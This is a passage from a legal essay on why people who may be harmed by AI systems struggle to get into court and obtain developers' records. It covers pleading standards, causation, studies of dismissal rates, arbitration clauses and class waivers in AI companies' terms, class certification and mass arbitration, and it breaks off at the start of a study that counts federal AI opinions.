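If the resident writes only that the developer "knew its model could disable a water utility", a judge would set aside that kind of assertion. If she adds that a former employee saw a report of a test in which the model wrote working code to shut off pumps, she has stated a fact, and the judge has to assume it is true. Without the former employee, she would probably lose, however damning the report is.

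A judge can let a plaintiff have a few documents before ruling on the motion to dismiss, a practice known as plausibility discovery. According to *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, the practice appears to be rare. A search found only fourteen district court cases that used the term, although some judges have allowed such discovery without using it. More than one appeals court has held that *Iqbal* forbids the practice.

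The Supreme Court has been more forgiving than *Iqbal* would suggest. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) counts only two of the Court's pleading decisions in the fifteen years after *Iqbal* in which the justices found that a complaint had too few facts. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court criticised an appeals court for reading the National Rifle Association's allegations in isolation and failing to draw reasonable inferences in its favour. The resident could cite this decision, but district judges decide most motions to dismiss, and they have had much more practice applying *Iqbal*.

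### Causation through other people's choices

A complaint must also make it plausible that the defendant caused the injury. Suppose an attacker really does shut down the pumps and the resident falls ill from untreated water. She now has an injury, but to sue the developer for negligence she would have to allege facts about each link between its model and her illness:

1. The attacker used this developer's model.
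2. The model gave him help that made a difference.
3. Reasonable safeguards would have prevented this.
4. His crime was foreseeable, so the law does not treat it as breaking the chain between the developer's carelessness and her illness.

The judge would not ask the plaintiff to prove any of this yet. But if the police found three companies' chatbots and a hacking manual on the attacker's laptop, the facts would point to the developer no more strongly than to a rival, or to the attacker alone. The logs that could settle the matter would be on the companies' servers. Kevin Hardwick, the Ohio firefighter, had a similar problem when he could not say which company's chemicals were in his blood.

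Later choices by others can weaken her complaint further. If the developer published the model's weights, somebody else may have removed the safeguards. The utility may have ignored a warning to update its software. The developer can offer the judge either of these as an alternative explanation, though more than one careless party can be liable for the same injury.

Foreseeability may be the easiest link to prove. Developers publish assessments of whether their models could help with cyberattacks, and a company that predicted a crime in its own assessment can hardly call it unforeseeable. The first two links are harder to prove unless the attacker's own records survive. Jane Doe, who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, had a much simpler chain to describe, with one user, one product and a warning from OpenAI's own system.

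### xAI v. OpenAI

A rich plaintiff can also fail at this stage. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's company xAI, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, in August. In September it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had arranged the departures to obtain trade secrets.

xAI knew a good deal about what its former employees had done. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), it alleged that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Two employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they took files. But OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles &amp; Olson (2025), argued in a motion to dismiss that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secrets. Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs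 staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* reports that Judge Rita Lin was leaning toward halting discovery until she had heard the motion.

Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026, writing that allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent." She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but she did not think the facts made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal. Her reasoning resembles Souter's in *Twombly*. A recruiter who sends encrypted messages to several engineers may be plotting a theft or may just be recruiting.

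The judge gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), the company asked for six months to investigate, and she refused because she thought it should have done so before suing. Its new complaint added details of how OpenAI had interviewed Li. On 15 June she dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she considered the interviews routine and did not want to expose employers to liability whenever they ask about a candidate's past work.

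Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this outcome whether xAI was right. There may have been nothing to find, or the evidence may be in messages that xAI never saw. The resident would be in a weaker position than xAI, which could at least examine its own servers and question its remaining staff.

Musk's companies X and xAI did better in Texas with a different claim, that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to thwart competition in AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that November, without explaining why. By February, OpenAI (2026) was itself asking for an order to compel discovery. Apple had publicly announced its arrangement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, which may have helped the plaintiffs because they did not have to guess that an agreement existed.

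### What the studies found

One company's experience is weak evidence of how often the plausibility standard stops a case. By the time Engstrom reviewed the research in a *Stanford Law Review* article, about twenty published and unpublished studies had tried to measure the effect of the two rulings.

Several early studies relied on Westlaw, a commercial database of legal opinions. In one of them, Patricia Hatamyar found that judges granted 46% of motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim in the two years before *Twombly* and 56% just after *Iqbal*. But Westlaw leaves out many rulings. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center (FJC), the federal courts' research agency, searched it for a sample of orders from court records and found 87% of those from eastern Arkansas but only 18% of those from Kansas. If Westlaw is more likely to include orders granting dismissal than orders denying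 it, studies that rely on it will overstate the grant rate.

In *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (2011), Cecil, Cort and colleagues at the FJC searched the electronic dockets of 23 district courts, which handle about half of all federal civil cases. They compared 2006 with 2010, and recent law graduates classified the judges' orders. Many judges had allowed plaintiffs to amend their complaints, so the team followed those cases further and reported the outcomes in *Update on Resolution of Rule 12(b)(6) Motions Granted with Leave to Amend* (2011).

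*Measuring the Impact of Plausibility Pleading* (Reinert, 2015) also compared 2006 with 2010, but separated individual from corporate plaintiffs and looked at how cases fared after the ruling. The consumer group Public Citizen summarised its dismissal rates.

| Measure | Study | Before *Twombly* | After *Iqbal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a motion to dismiss in the first 90 days (102,368 cases) | Cecil and colleagues | 4.0% | 6.2% |
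| Motions granted at least in part (1,921 orders) | Cecil and colleagues | 65.9% | 75.0% |
| Motions granted at least in part, with no chance to amend | Cecil and colleagues | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Motions the defendant ultimately won, after any amendments | Cecil and colleagues | 56.4% | 62.7% |
| Dismissals of individuals who had lawyers | Reinert | 42% | 59% |
| Dismissals of corporate plaintiffs | Reinert | 37% | 38% |

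After adjusting for the type of case, the court and whether the plaintiff had already amended the complaint, Cecil and colleagues found a significant increase in successful motions to dismiss only in cases over mortgages and other loans. These lawsuits had more than tripled after the housing crash, and judges dismissed them often, usually for reasons unrelated to *Iqbal*. The researchers therefore did not blame the Supreme Court for the rise in successful motions.

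For tort suits, the category closest to the resident's, the grant rate went from 70.0% to 71.8%. With 70 orders in the first period and 110 in the second, the study could easily have missed a real change of ten percentage points. The team also counted motions that attacked a complaint's legal theory as well as its facts, which would dilute any effect of a rule about facts. They excluded people without lawyers, which would leave out a suit like Tamlyn Hunt's against OpenAI, and they excluded dismissals for lack of standing.

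Reinert was much more pessimistic, concluding from his own results that *Iqbal*'s new standard had reduced access to justice with little measurable benefit. Individuals did far worse after the decision, while companies did about as well as before, and dismissals rose in civil rights and employment discrimination cases. The gap between individuals and companies makes it harder to believe that judges simply became stricter with everyone. But *Iqbal* may not have caused the gap, because the recession may have changed the kinds of suits that individuals brought.

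### Who still sues, and who still moves to dismiss

Part of the disagreement comes from the grant rate, which can stay the same while the law changes a great deal. Gelbach explains that a stricter standard affects how judges rule, which plaintiffs sue, which defendants file motions and which cases settle.

Suppose that under the old standard defendants moved to dismiss 100 complaints and judges granted 56 of the motions. Under a stricter standard, judges would grant 66 of the same 100. But the 20 plaintiffs with the weakest complaints, who would have lost under either standard, now decide not to sue, which leaves 46 grants out of 80. Defendants also file 40 motions against stronger complaints that they would previously have answered, and win 20 of them. As a result, 30 plaintiffs who would have reached discovery under the old standard no longer do. Yet a researcher would count 66 grants out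 of 120, or 55%, and might think that judges had become slightly more lenient.

Gelbach therefore estimated a minimum number of plaintiffs whom the change had hurt. The FJC's overall figures illustrate the method. For every 1,000 cases filed, defendants ultimately won about 23 motions before *Twombly* (56.4% of 40) and 39 after *Iqbal* (62.7% of 62). If the same disputes arose in both periods, at most 23 of the 39 plaintiffs who lost after *Iqbal* would also have lost before *Twombly*. The change therefore hurt at least 16 plaintiffs, about a quarter of the 62 who faced a motion.

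His own calculation, which left out the loan cases, gave a minimum of 15.4% in employment discrimination cases, 18.1% in civil rights cases and 21.5% in other cases. Some of these plaintiffs lost only part of their case, and others lost a settlement they would have received under the old rules. The estimate also depends on the disputes having stayed the same, which is doubtful in a recession.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from these data. Hoffman, in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, emphasises that a plaintiff was twice as likely to face a motion to dismiss after *Iqbal*. The FJC's adjusted estimate for a typical tort case did double, from 2.9% to 5.8%, but the unadjusted rate for all cases rose by just over half. Hubbard, in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, points out that such motions are rare, so Gelbach's minimum is only about 1% of all cases. Hubbard had estimated in an earlier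 study that *Twombly* had almost no effect on dismissals.

I think the 1% figure is too reassuring. It is a minimum, based on motions filed in the first 90 days. Older studies that followed cases to the end found such motions in 13% to 15% of them. Even 1% would be more than a thousand federal cases a year. The average also includes many disputes in which the plaintiff already has the evidence she needs, such as a missed payment under a contract. A suit over a concealed AI test would be among the most exposed to the standard.

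### Suits that nobody files

None of these studies can count the people who never sued. Judge Mark Kravitz, who chaired the federal committee on civil rules, wrote in 2011 that it was impossible to identify cases that plaintiffs had not filed because they feared the new standard. Some plaintiffs may have gone to state court instead. The FJC looked for indirect signs of this in cases that defendants moved to federal court, and found none.

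Hubbard has argued that the pleading standard hardly matters to these people. According to *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*, he reasons that lawyers want strong facts in any complaint because they raise the settlement price. A lawyer without such facts will expect to lose and will turn the client away, whatever the standard. The essay replies that this cannot be entirely right, since lawyers did file *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. A lawyer may also take a case with weak facts because she expects discovery to strengthen it or cares more about the cause than the fee.

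Suppose the resident's lawyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer's report is as alarming as she has heard. The suit might be worth filing if a short, general complaint were enough to obtain the report, but that 40% chance doesn't matter if a judge will almost certainly dismiss the complaint first.

Potential plaintiffs who never suspected anything are even harder to count, because the statistics cover only people who did. If no employee had talked, the resident would not have known about the test and would have had no reason to call a lawyer.

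### The case for early dismissal

Defenders of the standard argue that discovery is expensive, mostly for one side. A person suing a large company may have a few folders of documents, while the company has millions of emails. In *Twombly*, Souter worried that defendants would settle even "anemic" cases to avoid the cost. He doubted that judges could control the cost by managing discovery carefully, and thought summary judgment comes too late, after the company has already paid. Congress had acted on a similar worry in 1995 by pausing discovery in most securities suits while a motion to dismiss is pending.

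If a plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning $10 million, her claim is worth $500,000 on average. If fighting it would cost the company $3 million in discovery, the company would save money by settling for anything under $3.5 million. She could therefore demand several times what her claim is worth, and so could the next plaintiff. Early dismissal removes this pressure to settle and encourages lawyers to investigate before they sue.

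This argument applies strongly to AI developers, because they have many users and several rivals, and a rival could sue mainly to read their files. In xAI's case, Lin planned to set a deadline after which xAI could not claim more trade secrets. That would have made it harder for xAI to look through OpenAI's documents first and then decide what had been stolen. Sharing a report on how to disable a water utility would also be dangerous, even under a protective order.

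The evidence that early dismissal removes mainly bad cases is weak, however. If it removed mainly bad cases, the surviving cases should have been stronger on average, but Reinert found that they were less likely to succeed in 2010 than in 2006. Cecil and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Reinert looked at suits from the 1990s that trial judges had dismissed and appeals courts had revived. These suits succeeded about as often as other civil cases. This is some evidence that a good claim can begin with a thin complaint, although suits that win an appeal are probably better than most dismissed suits. Defenders of early dismissal can answer that its main benefit is deterring baseless suits, but researchers cannot count the suits it deters either.

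Gelbach also asked whether the suits that the standard stops are the ones with expensive discovery, but his data could not answer that. Discovery in the resident's suit would not have to be expensive, because she wants one report that the developer could find in an afternoon.

*Codifying Plausibility Discovery* proposes a compromise along these lines. A defendant who called a complaint implausible would have to admit the disputed allegations, deny them or say that it does not know. The plaintiff could then ask for a narrow set of documents that only the defendant has. The developer would have to say whether the report exists, and the resident might be able to read it before the judge ruled on plausibility. The proposal would not help her against a motion based on standing. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in 2009 to relax the plausibility standard by overturning the two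 rulings, but neither passed.

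## Surveys of arbitration clauses and class-action limits

A plaintiff with a clear injury and a plausible complaint may still never reach discovery in court, because she accepted an arbitration clause when she opened her account. The clause sends her dispute to a private decision-maker instead. Most of these clauses also bar class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many people with similar claims. Neither limit much affects the resident who fears for her water supply, since she may never have used the developer's product. The limits matter most when a company slightly harms each of its own customers.

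### How the clauses became enforceable

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925, when judges often refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate. The Act makes a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds for revoking any contract, such as fraud. If a company shows that a customer agreed to arbitrate, the judge must pause the customer's lawsuit while an arbitrator decides the dispute.

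In 2005, California's highest court held that a class-action ban in a standard consumer contract was usually too unfair to enforce if each customer had lost only a small sum. Vincent and Liza Concepcion relied on that rule when they sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone the company had advertised as free.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the federal Act overrode California's rule. Justice Scalia reasoned that class procedures make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants, so a state that requires them interferes with arbitration. Under AT&T's unusually generous terms, a customer who won more than the company's last settlement offer would get at least $7,500 and double her lawyer's fees. Justice Breyer, dissenting, still doubted that any rational lawyer would take a case worth $30.22.

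The Court went further in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013). A group of merchants accused American Express of using its market power to force high fees on them. Proving this would have required an economist's report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars and possibly more than $1 million, and no single merchant could recover more than $38,549. The merchants argued that a ban on class actions made their antitrust rights worthless. The Court enforced the ban by five votes to three. Scalia wrote that people still have the right to pursue a claim even if it is not worth the cost of proving it. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, gave "Too darn bad" as her summary of the majority's answer to the merchants.

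### Discovery before an arbitrator

In arbitration, the arbitrator decides how much evidence each side must hand over. Arbitration providers publish rules that usually allow less of this than a federal court would. JAMS, one of the largest providers, allows each side one deposition in its larger cases unless the arbitrator permits more, compared with ten under the federal rules. An arbitrator can order a company to produce a test report, but no rule requires her to order as much disclosure as a judge would.

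Records held by outsiders are harder to get. The Federal Arbitration Act lets arbitrators order a witness to bring documents to a hearing. Several federal appeals courts have held that it does not let arbitrators demand documents from an outsider before the hearing, although the Eighth Circuit disagrees. If a contractor had tested the developer's model, a plaintiff might not see the contractor's files until the hearing.

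A plaintiff who thinks the arbitrator allowed too little discovery can rarely do anything about it. A judge can set aside an award for a few reasons, including corruption and a refusal to hear material evidence, but an ordinary mistake is not one of them.

Documents a company hands over in arbitration usually stay private. Arbitrators hold closed hearings, there is no public docket, and arbitration providers seldom publish awards with reasons. California requires providers to post basic data on consumer cases, such as the company's name, who won and how much. Sometimes a winner asks a court to confirm an award, which can make the award public, but not necessarily the documents behind it. A reporter would learn almost nothing from these records about what a developer's tests had found.

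### How common the clauses are

The best data come from consumer finance. Congress told the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to study arbitration, and its *Arbitration Study* came out in 2015. The study found that banks with arbitration clauses in their credit card contracts held 53% of outstanding credit card debt, and banks with clauses in their checking account contracts held 44% of insured deposits. Among the largest mobile phone companies, the clauses covered more than 99% of subscribers. Nearly all the clauses barred class proceedings. Fewer than 7% of the credit card customers who had a clause knew that it stopped them from suing in court.

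Across the six markets the Bureau studied, customers brought only about 25 arbitrations a year for claims of $1,000 or less. Over five years, class settlements in consumer finance paid at least $1.1 billion to 34 million people. That is about $32 each, an amount few of them would have gone to an arbitrator to recover.

Defenders of arbitration can point out that, in the same study, most of the class actions ended without any payment to the class, and arbitrators usually reached a decision within months. Arbitration may well be the better procedure for someone who has lost $20,000 and has good records of her own, but it is a poor one for someone who has lost $30 and needs the company's records.

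In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule against using arbitration clauses to block class actions over financial products. Congress repealed it later that year, before companies had to comply.

Later surveys covered more of the economy. Alexander Colvin, a professor of conflict resolution at Cornell University, estimated in 2018 that employers required 60 million American workers to arbitrate disputes, more than half of the private-sector workers without a union. The law professor Imre Szalai found in 2019 that 81 of the 100 largest American companies, counting subsidiaries, had used arbitration agreements with consumers, and that 78 of the 81 had paired them with class-action waivers. He estimated that at least 826 million consumer arbitration agreements were in force, about two and a half for every person in the country.

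Figures for online services are less reliable. Two nearly identical pages on the monitoring site ConductAtlas classify Character.AI's clause differently. *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* describes it as a common type found on 113 of 325 platforms, while *Mandatory Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* describes it as an uncommon type found on 10 of 325. The count evidently depends on how the site sorts the clauses, so it would be unwise to rely on either number.

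### What six AI companies' terms provide

Only some AI companies use arbitration clauses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require arbitration, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class waiver. Grok's owner, formerly xAI, now does business as SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to sue in Texas. The comparison site Terms.Law describes Character.AI's arbitration clause. Google's general terms cover its Gemini app. Meta has separate terms for its various products, and the table includes Facebook's.

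| Company | Date of terms | Arbitration | Class waiver | Opt-out | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | Yes, through the provider NAM | Yes | 30 days | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | No | No | Not needed | San Francisco |
| Google | 22 May 2024 | No | No | Not needed | Santa Clara County, California |
| Meta (Facebook) | 1 January 2025 | No | No | Not needed | Northern California |
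| SpaceXSI (Grok) | 27 October 2026 | Only if the choice of court fails | Yes | 30 days in the 2025 terms | Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas |
| Character.AI | Undated copy | Yes, through JAMS | Yes | 30 days | Small claims only |

Someone with a small claim could therefore try to bring a class action against Anthropic, but not against OpenAI unless she got out of its arbitration clause. *Concepcion* protects class waivers that are part of an agreement to arbitrate, as OpenAI's is. SpaceXSI's is not, so if a Grok user sued in a Texas court, the judge would have to assess the waiver under other law.

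OpenAI's arbitration clause covers "any claims arising out of or relating to" its terms or services, including claims that arose before the terms existed. Before starting arbitration, a user must notify the company and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. Small claims are exempt. California's highest court ruled in 2017 that a contract cannot sign away the right to ask for a "public injunction", an order that mainly protects the general public, so OpenAI lets users ask a San Francisco court for one, but only after they have finished arbitrating everything else. A ChatGPT user who wanted a judge to make the product safer for everyone would probably have to wait many months before she could demand any documents in court.

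Businesses sign separate contracts, such as OpenAI's *Business Terms* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which govern companies that build on each developer's models. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for enterprises, each customer must have terms with its own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the enterprise contract does. Someone who talks to a shop's chatbot may therefore have agreed to limits that benefit a developer she has never heard of. A water utility that used a model in its control room would also be a customer, and would need to read its contract before planning a lawsuit.

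Employees can face the same restriction. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* covers claims about a person's application and, if the company hires her, her employment and dismissal. It also lets the arbitrator decide nearly every dispute over whether the agreement is valid. If OpenAI dismissed an engineer for objecting to a test result, she would ordinarily have to argue her case in private, even though employees are among the few people who know what the tests found.

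### People the clauses do not bind

Arbitration depends on consent, so a bystander can usually go to court. One example is the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one. Soelberg was the ChatGPT user, and Adams's estate is suing over what the product allegedly led him to do to her.

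The victims of an attack on a water utility would mostly be in Adams's position, which is a strong reason to think that arbitration clauses would not keep a developer's files closed after a catastrophe. But ChatGPT has very many users, and its developer could argue that a victim with an account had agreed to arbitrate any claim "relating to" its services. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death from an allergic reaction after a meal at a Disney resort. The company said he had agreed to arbitrate when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry, so no judge ruled on it.

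Minors can often cancel a contract they made, but courts don't always let them. In 2012 a federal judge in Illinois enforced Facebook's choice-of-court clause against teenagers because they had kept using the site. In a class action filed in October 2026 for two children in Hawaii, a parent argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. OpenAI allows users as young as 13 with a parent's permission.

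In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee about her family's dispute with Character.AI. Her son had used its product as a teenager and later harmed himself. She said the company argued that he had accepted its terms at 15, including a $100 cap on its liability, and warned that the family would be "stuck in appeals for years" unless they went to arbitration. When they did, she said, the company refused to take part. The company may dispute her account. Even a clause that a court would eventually reject can use up a family's time and money.

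Governments can also sue. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue an employer over its treatment of a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency had not signed it. The same reasoning should apply to the states suing OpenAI.

### How judges have treated AI companies' terms

Grok's owner twice failed to enforce its terms in the second half of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 that July for a month of SuperGrok, the premium version. He alleges that the company then charged him $30 a month for three more months because the subscription renewed automatically and he couldn't work out how to cancel it. He wants to represent other subscribers.

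On 22 October 2026, Judge Noël Wise refused to send a user's case to arbitration. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the sign-up page, far below the button he clicked, and the site never asked him to acknowledge them. She thought that he had no reason to keep reading once he had chosen how to sign up, and that he had therefore never agreed to arbitrate.

Wise adopted the reasoning of a ruling on the same sign-up page two months earlier. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that a privacy plaintiff named Skaggs avoided a transfer to Texas because gray and white text on a black background did not give him fair notice. The blog also notes that the company could easily fix this, for instance by asking for a second click. The two decisions therefore help people who signed up through the old page, but may do nothing for later users.

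A court can also refuse to enforce an arbitration clause if the company reserves too much power to change it. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce one against tenants who paid rent through an online portal. The operator could change the terms at any time without telling anyone, so under Maryland law its promise to arbitrate was not binding. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users and lets them reject new arbitration terms, so its clause would be much harder to challenge on the same grounds.

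ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that it had forced OpenAI to buy cloud computing only from Microsoft. Microsoft tried to use the arbitration clause they had agreed to with OpenAI, arguing that they were dodging it (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

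Plaintiffs have lost some of these disputes. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge would not pause the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude pictures that Grok had made of her. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, xAI also sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas, saying she had breached its terms by suing it in New York over similar images. Her lawyers call that "jurisdictional bullying". In its report on another case over fake images, KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, quotes Goldman describing courts as "inconsistent" on whether later changes to terms bind people who signed up earlier.

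Even a failed attempt to compel arbitration delays a lawsuit. Rose waited nearly five months after filing his complaint for a ruling on whether he could be in court. A company that loses such a motion can appeal at once, and in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a federal trial judge must halt the case, including discovery, until the appeal is over. California changed its procedure in 2024 so that an appeal no longer stops a state case automatically. A plaintiff who can choose between federal and California court may therefore get the company's documents sooner in California.

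### What a class has to show

If no contract clause prevents it, a person with a small claim can ask a judge to certify a class under Federal Rule 23. The class must be too large for every member to join the suit individually, and its members must share a common question of law or fact. The representative's claim must be typical of the class, and she must adequately protect the other members' interests. For most damages classes, the judge must also find that common questions outweigh individual ones and that a class action is better than other ways of resolving the dispute.

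A class that seeks only an injunction does not have to meet those last two conditions. This could suit people who share a danger from one AI model, since a single order to fix the model would protect them all. But the representative would still need standing of her own, which is the harder problem, as the resident's case showed.

*Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) is the leading case on class actions that include people who are not yet ill. Twenty companies that had made asbestos products negotiated a settlement covering perhaps millions of exposed people, including some with cancer and others with no symptoms. The lawyers filed the complaint, the answer and the settlement on the same day, so the case was never litigated before it settled.

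The Supreme Court rejected the class because its members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, some of them smoked, and the law varied by state. Their interests also differed, since those with cancer wanted large payments immediately, while healthy members wanted a fund that would still have money decades later. Justice Ginsburg added that many healthy people might not know they had been exposed or understand what they were giving up, so notifying them might not be enough.

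AI risks would fit a class better in one respect, because if a developer's model endangers a town's water, everyone there faces much the same danger from the same product. But if the plaintiffs sought money after an attack, their claims would differ again, since one resident might have spent a month in hospital and her neighbour might have bought bottled water.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made it harder for plaintiffs to show the common question that a class action requires. The answer to that question must resolve an issue central to all their claims at once. The plaintiffs alleged that Wal-Mart had discriminated in pay and promotion against about 1.5 million women who had worked there. The company had left those decisions largely to local managers, and the Court found, by five votes to four, nothing that tied the millions of separate decisions together.

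Whether an AI company's users can meet this requirement depends on the complaint. If they allege that the company skipped a safety test before release, they share a common question, which is whether it ran the test. Users who complain of bad advice from a chatbot have had millions of different conversations, and the company would argue that each needs its own trial.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether a judge can certify a class when some of its members were not injured. In *TransUnion* it held that everyone who recovers damages must have standing, but left open whether a judge can certify the class before knowing who does. It agreed to answer a version of that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* (2025), in which blind patients complained that they could not use a laboratory company's check-in kiosks. The class might have included blind people who never wanted to use a kiosk. The Court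 heard argument but dismissed the case without deciding it. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that a damages class cannot include uninjured members.

Appeals courts therefore still disagree about how many uninjured people a class can include. The D.C. Circuit upheld a refusal to certify a class of railway customers in 2019 when about 12.7% of them appeared to have suffered no harm. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2022 that a class can sometimes include more than a trivial number of uninjured people. In Rose's case, some SuperGrok subscribers presumably wanted their subscriptions to renew and lost nothing. If they made up 10% of a million subscribers, there would be 100,000 people to identify and exclude, and a company in a strict circuit would use that number to oppose the class.

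### Thirty dollars, a million times

Suppose a developer advertises a $30 monthly subscription as thoroughly tested for safety but has skipped the tests. A million people each buy one month. To prove that the testing was inadequate and the product was worth less than they paid, they need an expert to review the developer's internal records, for a total fee of $500,000. One user in a thousand opts out of the arbitration clause before the deadline.

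| | One user | 1,000 users who opted out | A class of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $30 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Expert's cost per user | $500,000 | $500 | $0.50 |

Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Even if the users who opted out pooled everything they might win, they could not pay the expert, because her bill would take the full winnings of 16,667 users.

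A lawyer for the whole class might receive a quarter of the $30 million, or $7.5 million. If the case cost her $2 million in expenses and time, she would break even on average with a 27% chance of winning. She could also ask for more in discovery, because a judge would think it far more proportionate to make a developer search its test records for a $30 million claim than for a $30 one.

Critics of class actions would say that the lawyer gains more than her clients do. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that in the typical consumer settlement it studied, 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim. Here the developer has everyone's payment details and could refund them directly, but many companies don't have those details. If the aim is to bring out evidence, the number of people who file claims doesn't matter, because the lawyer gets the same records either way.

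If a court enforces the class waiver, this suit doesn't happen and the records stay with the developer. A state attorney general could still sue on behalf of all one million customers, if her office heard about the missing tests and had the staff to pursue the case.

### Mass arbitration

Lawyers have responded to class waivers by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Companies usually promise to pay most of the arbitration fees, since courts might reject a clause that charged a customer hundreds of dollars to complain about $30. In 2018 about 12,500 Uber drivers filed demands, and at $1,500 each the company faced almost $19 million in fees before an arbitrator had considered any claim. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. After receiving more than 75,000 demands over its Alexa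 devices, Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, allowing its customers to sue in court again.

Some companies now resist the arbitration they chose. Atkins (2026) reports in *'The Shoe Is On The Other Foot'* that Meta asked a federal judge to move new arbitration demands over social media addiction into court. The judge said she had no jurisdiction over the demands, and remarked that big companies insist on arbitration and then complain about it.

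OpenAI's terms include a rule that limits this tactic. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Suppose 50,000 of the million subscribers filed demands and the fee was $1,500, as in Uber's case. Without batching, the developer would owe $75 million in fees over claims worth $1.5 million, and would be eager to settle. Batches of 50 would reduce the fees to $1.5 million, and the developer might then prefer to fight.

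The Ninth Circuit has put some limits on such rules. In 2024 it refused to enforce Ticketmaster's terms, which let a few test cases decide the claims of people who had no chance to take part and gave customers hardly any right to discovery. OpenAI's batches are less drastic because each claimant is a party to the arbitration that decides her claim.

Mass arbitration works better with larger claims. FKKS's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable*, a law firm article, describes a May 2026 class action accusing OpenAI of letting outsiders collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff thinks the class has millions of members, and the law allows $5,000 for each violation. If the arbitration clause holds and members file individually, a batch of 50 would have at least $250,000 at stake, compared with $1,500 in the subscription example. That might pay for an expert to examine OpenAI's records,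 and lawyers could use the same expert in many batches. The arbitrators would still hear the expert's evidence in private, or not at all if OpenAI settled first.

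## Counts of AI lawsuits compared with reported AI harms

If the rules on standing, harm, pleading and arbitration stop as many plaintiffs as the rulings suggest, the AI disputes that judges decide should differ from the AI harms that people report. Nobody has good data on all courts, but researchers have made a rough comparison for federal courts.

### What federal judges write about

For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and two colleagues at the University of Washington collected federal court opinions about AI. They searched GovInfo, the government's public archive, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept opinions only if the search term appeared in the first ten pages. Their last search, on 25 April 2026, gave them 727 opinions. One author read each opinion and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The remaining 559 go back to 2006.

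To sort the opinions, the team began with a list of AI policy problems that the law professor Ryan Calo published in 2017. His list included justice and equity, safety and certification, and the displacement of workers. In each of five rounds, the researchers separately sorted ten random opinions, settled their disagreements and revised the list. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then sorted the remaining opinions.

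Two people checked a random sample of 50 of the model's answers, and the researchers report a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement on a fifth of the opinions, a kappa of 0.86 would mean agreement on about 44 of the 50.

| Kind of dispute | Opinions | Example |
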